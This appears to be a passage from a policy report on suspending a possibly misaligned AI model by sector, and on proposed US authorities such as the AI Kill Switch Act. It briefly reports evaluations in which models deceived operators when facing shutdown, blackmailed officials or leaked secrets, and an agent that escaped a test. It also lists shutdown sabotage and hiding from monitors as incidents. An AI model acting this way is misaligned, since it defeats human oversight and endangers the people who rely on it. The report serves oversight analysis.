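One objection to suspending a model sector by sector is that it only moves the risk elsewhere, because the model's work still has to be done. If the hospital in the four-sector example loses its summariser, the supplier may run the product on a different model, clinicians may paste notes into a public chatbot, or they may go back to reading the notes themselves. All of these carry risks.

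Displaced risk is risk that reappears in another model, place or field because of the suspension, so it excludes risk that was already there. A bank's fraud screen may be dangerous if it runs on the same model as a hospital's summariser, but suspending the summariser does not make the fraud screen more dangerous.

### An illustrative calculation

The following account is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It estimates how a suspension changes the harm to expect in one sector:

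Change in expected harm = −pH + F + sqH + ukpH

- p is the chance that the model is misaligned.
- H is the harm it would do in the sector if it were.
- F is the harm from the fallback, such as mistakes and delays while people, older systems or a new model take over.
- s is the share of the work that moves to another model, and q is the chance that this model is misaligned too.
- u is the share that moves to unsupervised use of the same model, for example through clinicians' own chatbot accounts, and k is how much worse that use is than the supervised product.

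A negative result means that the suspension reduces expected harm. Suppose p is 0.1, H is 1,000 and F is 20, in some unit such as serious injuries. Suppose also that half the work moves to another model, which has a 6% chance of being misaligned, and 30% moves to unsupervised use that is one and a half times as harmful. People and older systems do the remaining 20%.

| Case | Risk removed | Fallback | Other model | Unsupervised use | Change in expected harm |
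|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector suspension, u = 0.3 | −100 | 20 | 30 | 45 | −5 |
| Sector suspension, u = 0.4 | −100 | 20 | 30 | 60 | +10 |
| Model halt, s = 0.8, F = 20 | −100 | 20 | 48 | 0 | −32 |
| Model halt, s = 0.8, F = 60 | −100 | 60 | 48 | 0 | +8 |

In the first row, the suspension removes 100 units of expected harm, but 75 come back through the other model and unsupervised use. The fallback adds another 20, so the suspension is barely worthwhile. It does more harm than good if unsupervised use exceeds one third of the work. In the second row, unsupervised use rises from 30% to 40%, and 90 units come back. The suspension still eliminates 10 units, but the fallback adds more harm than that.

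A model halt sets u to zero because nobody can use the model. Most people who would have got around a sector suspension use another model instead, which raises s to 0.8. Expected harm then falls by 32 if the fallback works as well as before. But if hospitals, banks, hauliers and phone companies all need a replacement in the same week, they will compete for the same temporary staff and spare computing capacity. If this raises F to 60, expected harm rises by 8. With these numbers, a halt is better than the first sector suspension as long as F stays below 47.

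Under this formula, a suspension helps only if p(1 − uk) is greater than F/H + sq. If uk reaches 1, unsupervised use brings back all of the original risk, so even the strongest suspicion can't justify a suspension. At k = 1.5, this would happen if two thirds of the work moved to unsupervised use.

The first result is also very sensitive to p, the chance of misalignment. It turns positive if p is below about 9% instead of 10%, and nobody can measure the chance of a hidden goal that precisely. A regulator therefore could not use the formula to decide a case. It is more useful for working out which quantities to investigate and which ones a regulator could change.

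The account includes the harm in only one sector, so it understates the benefit of a halt, which would also remove the risk from the other three. It treats all uses within a sector as equally dangerous. It leaves out the value of anything regulators learn, as well as changes over time, although the fallback may improve with practice and people may find more ways around a suspension. It also treats q as independent of p, but evidence against one model may also count against its replacement. If regulators raised q from 0.06 to 0.1 for that reason, the first result would change from −5 to +15.

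### Work that moves to another model

Researchers have measured how often models share mistakes, but not how often two models share a hidden goal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

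Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers using language models to screen job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% received none. Likewise, if a regulator made every hospital stop using one model and let each choose its own replacement, the replacements might fail the same patients.

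Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing a model from a different family avoids this problem. They gave 15 open-weight models pairs of claims, of which exactly one was true, and counted how often two models both accepted the false one. This depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors. If the error rates are a and b and the correlation is r, the rate of shared errors is:

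ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Shared errors include the overlap that would occur by chance and the extra overlap from correlated errors. In one of the two main comparisons, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In the other comparison, the rate rose slightly. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

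The formula explains why changing model families helped so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second model's error rate lowers that share to 6.3%. A hospital replacing a suspect model should therefore care more about how well the new model does the task than about who made it.

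Other results are mixed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed on the same 5% or so of questions in one mathematics test, but that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests this may be because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, which may also give them shared weaknesses.

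All of this evidence concerns mistakes. Two models can misread the same question without having the same goals, so the correlation between their errors cannot simply be used as q in the formula. Evidence about misaligned behaviour is more relevant, and it shows much larger differences between models.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 35 simulated workplaces across seven industries, including healthcare and finance. Each model worked as an agent with routine tasks and tools such as email. During the tasks, it encountered a threat, such as its own planned shutdown, and a chance to respond harmfully, such as by deceiving its operators. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times per model and used another language model to judge the results. The highest and lowest rates of misaligned behaviour were 62 percentage points apart. Two Gemini models had the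 highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates near zero under every type of threat.

If those differences carry over to real work, a replacement could be much safer than the suspended model or much worse. They may not carry over, because developers have released newer models since the test, and a model that behaved well because it recognised a test would also have scored near zero. Low scores do not mean a company's models are always safe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when their goals conflicted with their employer's.

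Before ordering the suspension, regulators could reduce q by giving the likely replacements the same test that raised the suspicion. This would take little extra work, since the test would already exist. If the replacements failed too, suspending only one model would make little sense.

### Where Claude's customers went in June 2026

The June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models gives some evidence about which replacements customers choose, but it was not a sector suspension and it lasted less than three weeks.

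The data that most suggest a move to other developers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one account. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's weekly share of the text that customers sent to models there.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
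| 9 to 15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16 to 22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23 to 29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The post concludes that GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the figures do not establish this. Anthropic's share had risen during the week it released Fable 5, and it fell to only 1.5 percentage points below its level in the week before that release. Z.ai also released a strong, cheap new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the shutdown, and would probably have gained customers anyway. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week had all been Chinese.

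The shutdown probably helped Z.ai. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that the shutdown made developers and businesses reconsider their dependence on American technology. But Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters on 2 July, quoted an analyst who expected customers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 without immediately replacing OpenAI or Anthropic. Another expert told them that large companies usually need several months to move their AI systems. Banks and other regulated businesses were particularly reluctant to use Chinese models.

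Spending by American businesses hardly changed. Ramp, which manages business expenses, analyzed its customers' payment records in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share stayed almost flat at 39.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that bought AI used marketplaces like OpenRouter, and 93% of those also paid Anthropic.

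The most likely explanation is that most customers used one of Anthropic's older models and few had come to rely on Fable 5. Even in July, after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the text processing that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Anthropic itself used an older model as a substitute when the restored Fable 5 passed some blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

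Switching to an older model from the same developer is a better response to a jailbreak in one model than to suspected misalignment, which the older model may share. If a regulator suspended one model, most of the sector might move to the most closely related one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify which related models the order covers and find out what replaced the suspended model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to keep records of when they lost access and which substitute they used. A regulator could require the same records.

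Automatic switching to a backup model could make it harder to see risk moving elsewhere after a suspension. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI, says that most application developers keep a live backup with a different provider. These backups keep the product running, but they can also move medical or banking work to a model that nobody has checked for that purpose. If most developers in a sector have chosen the same backup, the whole sector may come to depend on another single model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that individual firms cannot see this shared dependence.

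### Unsupervised use of the same model

A sector suspension is easiest to get around when the public can still use the model. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which followed a privacy order, shows how people behave when a government suddenly blocks a popular model.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. If output changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

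"The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI" found that Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had no significant effect on programmers' overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. They may have done more because ChatGPT's code in early 2023 often contained errors that beginners took a long time to find. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change significantly, although they closed fewer of the problems logged on their projects.

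These results replaced an earlier, more dramatic finding. In the first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied about 8,000 users and found that those who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days, after which their activity recovered. People still cite this figure, but the later version has a larger sample and broader measures of output. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The studies measured different things, but together they suggest that any loss of output was modest.

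There is clearer evidence that people looked for ways around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale on the first working day of the ban, and by about 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9% over the week.

Neither figure gives a value for u. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, and someone who searches for a VPN may not install one. The searches fell back within days, perhaps because people had found a way in or had given up. Tor bridges also had few users to begin with. People had less reason to get around the ban because GitHub's coding assistant and some rival chatbots still worked.

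A sector suspension would be easier to get around than a general ban. A doctor whose hospital had to stop using its AI summariser would not need a VPN, because the model's public chatbot would still be legal and available on the doctor's phone. The hospital could block the chatbot on its own network and discipline staff who used it for patients' notes. Those measures would work better in a hospital than among the general public, but the hospital could not see what staff did on their own devices.

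Surveys show that many people already use chatbots at work without permission. In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% said they had used consumer AI tools at work that their employer had not approved, and 51% said they did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from drawing attention to unapproved use. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, 20% said they used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those, 29% used it to write documents after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. The survey did not establish how many had their practice's approval.

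These surveys measure habits rather than reactions to a suspension. Some people who already use an unapproved chatbot would continue, and their use would not count towards u because the suspension did not cause it. But they might use the chatbot more if the approved product disappeared, since they already know how to use it. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of those using unapproved tools said their employer offered no alternative. A suspension would therefore probably cause less unsupervised use if staff had an approved replacement.

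The value of k depends on the type of risk. For ordinary mistakes, unsupervised use is probably worse, because the hospital keeps no record of it, nobody has tested the model on that task, and staff get no warning when the model changes. For misalignment, unsupervised use may sometimes be safer, because a public chatbot can only produce text for a person to read, while an approved product may be able to act by itself. For example, if the haulier's dispatcher asks a chatbot for a route, the chatbot cannot send the instruction to a driver. If k were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the first result in the table would be −35 instead of −5.

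### People and older systems

The harm from going back to people or older systems depends on how much everyone relied on the model. AI outages provide some evidence of this harm, although they end within hours. ChatGPT had problems for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. Reports of this and similar outages mostly describe interrupted work, not injuries. They suggest that this harm was low for most uses at the time, but many more businesses have since given AI agents tasks that used to need staff.

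Outages also show that backups can fail together. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had problems shortly after ChatGPT went down. TechCrunch suggested that users leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded them, though neither company confirmed it. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, cut off access to both ChatGPT and Claude. An integrator with contracts for both could not have switched from one website to the other. The risk of overload is another reason to expect a halt to raise F more than a suspension in one sector would.

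People may also be worse at a task after they have used AI for it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop, and the AI was a specialised image tool, not a general-purpose model. But if the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume its staff will work as well without the model as they did before they had it.

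The best-known example of a dangerous fallback is many Americans' switch from flying to driving after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Driving is much more dangerous per mile, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that the switch led to about 1,600 extra road deaths over the following year. In 2009, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon allowed for weather, road conditions and other factors and put the toll at up to 2,300.

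Researchers disagree about why US road deaths rose after the September 11 attacks. Su and colleagues found in 2009 that the increase was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and linked it to stress and drink-driving rather than a national move from planes to cars. Even if the larger estimates of deaths from that move are right, a regulator's order did not cause them, because flights resumed within days and people chose not to take them.

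The case shows that harm from a fallback can be large and hard to see. The extra deaths happened in separate crashes across the country, and researchers could find them only by comparing total deaths with those in earlier years. If hospitals lost a summariser and clinicians missed a few more allergies, perhaps nobody would connect those mistakes with the suspension. A regulator would need to record error rates before the suspension and keep measuring them afterwards.

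The comparison is imperfect because flying was safer than driving in 2001, whereas regulators in the four-sector example suspect that the model is more dangerous than the people who would replace it. Going back to people would be a mistake only if they did the work worse than the model, after allowing for the chance that the model was misaligned.

### How a suspension spreads between authorities

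The formula covers one sector, but after one regulator suspends a model, others may follow. Aviation regulators followed one another in this way when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. A Lion Air flight had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX 8 |
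| 11 | Indonesia | Grounded its airlines' MAX 8 aircraft for inspection |
| 11 | United States | Told other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore and Australia | Suspended flights by the aircraft to and from their airports |
| 12 | United Kingdom, then the European Union | Barred it from their airspace |
| 12 | India | Grounded it |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded it |

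China, whose airlines had about a quarter of the roughly 390 aircraft in service, was the first to ground them. Its regulator acted before the crashes had been explained, pointing out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. On the evening of 12 March, after most large aviation markets had acted, the US Federal Aviation Administration still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, a few hours after Canada did, when new satellite data became available.

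The partial grounding therefore lasted about two days, and there is little sign that it moved risk elsewhere. Airlines could not easily send their aircraft to countries that still allowed them, because an airliner needs a route, crews and permission to land. Instead, they cancelled flights or used older aircraft with good safety records. In the formula, u was close to zero and q was low.

The early groundings probably contributed to the later ones, because each made it harder for the remaining authorities to defend doing nothing. Canada and the United States also had the satellite data as a reason to act. No one can say how long the United States would have waited if China and Europe had not acted.

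Authorities were much less united about when to end the grounding. The United States cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021. China set its conditions in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. If several regulators suspended an AI model, its developer might have to satisfy each one separately, and a model that was safe enough to return could stay out of use in some places for years.

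A suspension of an AI model would spread less easily from hospitals to banks than the grounding of the 737 MAX spread from China to Europe. Aviation authorities all had power over the same aircraft, knew which airlines flew it and had seen the same two crashes. A bank supervisor would have to decide whether a medical regulator's evidence was relevant to fraud screening, and might not know which banks used the model. The national blocks on Grok that followed one another quickly in January 2026 resemble the 737 MAX case more closely, because those authorities were reacting to the same images.

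A ban in one sector does not always spread to others. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products, but Ramp's figures show Anthropic was still gaining business customers four months later. The dispute was about military use, so it gave banks and hospitals no reason to think the models were unsafe.

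### The case for starting with one sector

Supporters of suspending a model in one sector can accept that some risk moves elsewhere and still argue that suspension is the right first step.

A regulator can start by suspending the uses where a misaligned model could do the most damage. The formula assumes the same H for all work in a sector, but a model that sends instructions to drivers can do more harm than one that drafts letters. The most dangerous products are often the hardest to copy with a public chatbot, because they need to connect to the organisation's own systems. Suspending only those products could remove much of the risk while causing little unsupervised use.

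A suspension in one sector also tests the fallback on a manageable scale. If hospitals discover that their backup model cannot handle the load, banks can fix the same problem before they need to switch. If other sectors learn from the suspension how to keep F low, a later halt that would have been a bad option could become a good one.

The suspension could also produce evidence. Suppose hospitals have had a series of unexplained errors, and half of them stop using the model a month before the others. If errors decline that month only at the hospitals that stopped first, the model is a likely cause. Regulators would have to plan in advance to record errors and stagger the dates. This would provide better evidence of visible failures than of a hidden goal that had not yet affected anyone, but it would still be more useful than the separate complaints regulators have now.

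Finally, one regulator's decision may lead others to act, or lead the developer to fix the model for everyone, and this could outweigh the direct effect. Suppose a suspension adds 10 units of harm in its own sector, as in the second row of the table, and the same model carries 100 units of expected harm in each of the other three. If the suspension raises the chance of removing those 300 units by five percentage points, the expected benefit is 15 units. The suspension would then be worthwhile overall, before counting any harm from fallbacks in the other sectors.

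Waiting for enough evidence to justify a halt across all sectors leaves the model running in the most dangerous products. Few public bodies could order such a halt anyway, so a medical or transport regulator must often choose between suspending the model in its own sector and doing nothing.

This is a strong case, but parts of it depend on things that regulators do not yet do. A suspension produces evidence only if someone measures errors before and after it, and it prompts other regulators to act only if they hear about it and can tell which of their own firms use the model. If the medical regulator announced that it had dealt with the model, other regulators might even feel less need to look into it.

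### When each side is right

The objection that suspension moves the risk elsewhere is right when people can easily reach the same model another way, the replacement is likely to have the same fault, or losing the product is itself dangerous. Supporters of suspension are right when the regulator can control who uses the model, someone has tested a replacement, and the suspended uses are more dangerous than whatever takes their place. The four products in the example differ widely on these points.

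| Product | Unsupervised use if suspended | Likely fallback | Effect of a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summariser | Likely, since clinicians can paste notes into a chatbot | Reading the notes, which takes time | Could easily do more harm than good without an approved replacement |
| Bank's fraud screen | Unlikely, because staff cannot paste in millions of payments | An older screening system, if the bank has kept it | Worthwhile if the older system still works |
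| Haulier's dispatch tool | Possible, but a chatbot cannot instruct drivers by itself | Human dispatchers | Probably reduces risk |
| Phone company's chatbot | Possible, since customers can ask a public chatbot | Call-centre staff | Little harm either way, apart from longer waits |

Halting a model everywhere works better than suspending it in one sector when unsupervised use is the main problem, because a sector regulator cannot stop clinicians from using a chatbot that is open to everyone. But if the model is open-weight, some unsupervised use will continue whatever the developer does. A halt also requires enough working fallbacks for every sector at once, which nobody has yet tested. In June 2026 customers could turn to older Claude models, but hospitals or banks might have to avoid those too if they suspected a problem with the developer's training methods.

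Regulators can influence most of these conditions before they suspect any particular model. A medical regulator could require hospitals to keep an approved second model from a different developer and to practise working without either model. It could also test both models for the same faults and agree with other regulators on how to share the results. These steps would reduce F, q and u, and make a halt less dangerous.

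## Proposals for authority over the underlying model

The four regulators in the example have a reason to halt the model but no power to do so, and the public bodies that might have that power would need some other reason to use it. Some governments and commentators think existing regulators can manage with their current powers. Others want a single public authority that can act on the model itself.

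### The case for existing regulators

In the White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026), the Trump administration asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators with subject expertise. It treated advanced models separately. It wanted national-security agencies to have the technical skill to understand what these models can do and to plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers, but it did not ask Congress to let those agencies stop a model.

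The administration also wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and to bar states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

The UK has followed a similar policy since a 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply, such as safety and fairness. The government argued that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with the work of expert regulators. It accepted in 2024 that highly capable general-purpose models were a harder case because their risks could fall outside any one regulator's remit. Later that year, a new government promised legislation on the most powerful models. But Schwab and colleagues counted the UK's binding provisions in mid-2026 and found none that placed a duty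 on the provider of a general-purpose model.

The best reason for this policy is sector regulators' expertise. A medical regulator knows that omitting an allergy is more serious than misspelling a name, and it knows what hospitals will do if they lose a product. Sector regulators can also keep their rules in proportion to the danger, with stricter controls for a model that sends drivers out at night than for one that drafts letters for a bank.

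Dividing authority may also limit the damage when one regulator makes a mistake or becomes too close to the industry it oversees. For example, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and it was among the last regulators to ground the aircraft.

But this safeguard worked because every aviation authority could ground the same aircraft. The regulators in the four-sector example control different products, so a bank supervisor cannot make up for a medical regulator's failure to act. Knowing about medicine or banking also doesn't help much in finding out what goals a model learned in training, so each of the four regulators would have to hire scarce specialists to examine the same model. Critics of the UK's policy add that some fields have no strong regulator at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, gave recruitment as an example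 in 2023.

The export-control order of June 2026 also weakens the case for leaving the law alone. A model was still halted, but because no authority had been designated, the halt came from the Commerce Department under an export law, with no published plan for hospitals or banks. The expertise argument is a good reason to keep sector regulators in charge of products, but it does not justify leaving nobody in charge of the model.

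### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) justifies the bill by citing the recent Hugging Face break-in and the June order, in which the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used export law.

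The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It would impose duties on any company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Both a model's developer and a cloud company that sells the model could meet this definition.

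Both thresholds could exclude models in odd ways. If cloud computing becomes cheaper, the bill could stop covering a model that hasn't changed. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it excludes new ones. Claude Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. CISA could correct both problems, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national-security capabilities and how developers release their weights.

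The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
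- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This list covers what the regulators suspect better than any existing power does. The last item is close to a definition of misalignment, and it can apply even if no one has died. California's and New York's reporting laws, by comparison, require death or injury before a loss of control counts. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system that disobeys its operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure, which in US policy includes health care, finance, transport and communications.

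Companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident, including slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

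An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, tells operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied. CISA then checks.
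4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability or to report an incident within 15 days, the maximum would be $2 million a day.

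### Testing the bill on the example

If the four regulators had only a suspicion, based on tests in which the model behaved deceptively, Homeland Security could not issue an emergency order, because an order requires an incident to have already occurred outside testing. Brad Carson, a supporter of the bill who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the sponsors' press release that it would empower the government to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill's text, that phrase appears only in the graduated measures that CISA must consider when it writes its rules.

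Suppose the fault has started to cause harm. The model falsely reports to the bank that it has checked payments, and it sends out a tired driver who crashes. The harm is well below ten deaths or $100 million. Homeland Security might argue that the model concealed its actions from the bank's monitoring, or that it was pursuing a goal nobody intended. The developer would answer that the model had made a mistake. Whether the model pursued an unintended goal or made an ordinary error is the hardest technical question in the example. The bill would assign that question to CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

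A good reason to exclude testing is that developers might test less if every bad behaviour that testers deliberately provoked counted as an incident. But testing is also where people are most likely to find a hidden goal before it does harm. A better rule might allow bad behaviour in a test to justify further investigation or a temporary restriction, but not an immediate shutdown.

The exclusion may even keep the bill from covering the two events that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models. Homeland Security could reply that once the agent had escaped, the test was no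 longer in a "controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. The bill fits the Fable 5 case even less well, because although Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards, there was no public evidence that it had pursued its own goal or caused serious damage.

The bill gives sector regulators no role. The Secretary does not have to ask the FDA how an order would affect patients, or ask a bank supervisor whether the older fraud screens still work. Only the company that receives an order can petition against it, so a hospital that depends on the model could not use the bill's petition process to ask for more time. The hospital might not receive the developer's notice either, because the developer may know only about the software company that built the summariser.

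Homeland Security could limit the damage because an order can suspend a pattern of use instead of the whole model. The Secretary could stop the model from dispatching drivers and leave the hospital's summaries running. The developer would then be suspending the model's use in one sector, which no sector regulator can now order it to do. This would still depend on the developer knowing which requests came from hauliers.

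For open-weight models, the shutdown requirement would mean little, because it could not reach downloaded copies.

### The bill's progress

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when the bill would otherwise lapse. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party takes control of the House in January. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but that result is little help in deciding who should be able to order a shutdown.

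Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create federal oversight of advanced models. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that stops states from going further.

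### A regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, four months after opposing a new rulemaking body, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does.

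FINRA is a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and generally must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than the government and hire people who understand the models. It might also fit the March framework, which supported industry-led standards.

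Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind at the time, proposed a version that same month. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The board would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the board would review models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

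The comparison with FINRA has two weaknesses. First, FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an AI regulator that halted one of them would be acting against one of its main funders. Second, FINRA's power comes from an act of Congress. A president could set up a voluntary AI body by executive order, but the order alone could not make developers join or obey it.

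The plan also left out much of what matters in the four-sector example. Claims Journal reports that it was unclear which assessments the administration wanted, who would pay for them, and what the SEC would do. A review before release might find a hidden goal at the best time, before any hospital bought a product, but the regulators in the example suspect a model already in use. They would need the body to accept evidence from hospitals and banks, reopen its assessment and order a withdrawal.

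*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, argues that design choices will determine whether an AI regulator works. The administration has not yet publicly made those choices. *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, published by The Information, reports that officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation before work on it stalled.

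### Amodei's proposals and the objections to them

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legislation to apply while developers are still building models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

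AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the more specific parts of the plan in VandeHei and Allen's Axios column. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said on the same day that laboratories should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems.

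The outside evaluators could help most in the four-sector example, because they might find signs of a hidden goal in the developer's internal test results that no hospital or bank could detect. This would help the sector regulators only if the evaluators could alert them, directly or through another authority. The speed limit would not help the hospital directly, but it could stop a misaligned model from passing on its faults to a successor. A power to block releases would be useful before launch, but it would not automatically include a power to withdraw a model from customers who already depend on it.

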